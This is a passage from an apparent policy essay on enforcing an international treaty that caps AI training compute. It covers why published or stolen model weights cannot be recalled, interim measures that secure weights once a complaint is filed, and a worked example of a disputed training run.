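A ruling can take away chips, cancel a licence or correct a declaration long after the event. It can also order A to delete a model, which works if inspectors can account for every copy. Once A has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall them.

Released model weights are hard to recall, and Scher and colleagues' draft already has to accept this for existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released the weights of many of them. The draft limits further training of those models to 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 chips could do in about three days, but it does not try to stop people from using the models. If someone released a model that was dangerous simply to run, governments would need to control the everyday use of AI as well as its training, which Scher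 and colleagues expect to be much more invasive. Research findings are equally hard to recall, because a better training method stays known after the project that found it has closed.

Theft would have the same result as publication. If A's model has 100 billion parameters of two bytes each, the file is 200 gigabytes. A 25-gigabit-per-second connection, the speed at which the draft starts to treat separate machines as one cluster, could copy it in about a minute. The draft gives A 24 hours to admit inspectors. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site during that time, but those searches would not stop a network transfer.

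The treaty should therefore secure the weights before the parties settle whether the run was a breach. Once a complaint is filed, the treaty could automatically bar A from publishing the model or moving it off the site, and require A to restrict the site's outside connections. This would do little harm to a lawful developer beyond delaying its launch. Stopping the computing would do more harm, so it should require some evidence from inspectors.

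Suppose B had complained on the eighth day of A's run. By B's count, A had used about 5.5 x 10^23 FLOP and could train for another six and a half days before reaching the cap. The technical body could let A continue until then, so A would lose no computing time while it prepared its answer. If the inspectors found from A's logs that the chips had been doing less than B assumed, they would correct the count and the run would go on. Otherwise A would save the model and stop, and the arbitrators could take the time they needed to decide what "training" means. If B complained only after the run had ended, the ban on releasing the model would be the only interim measure that could still help.
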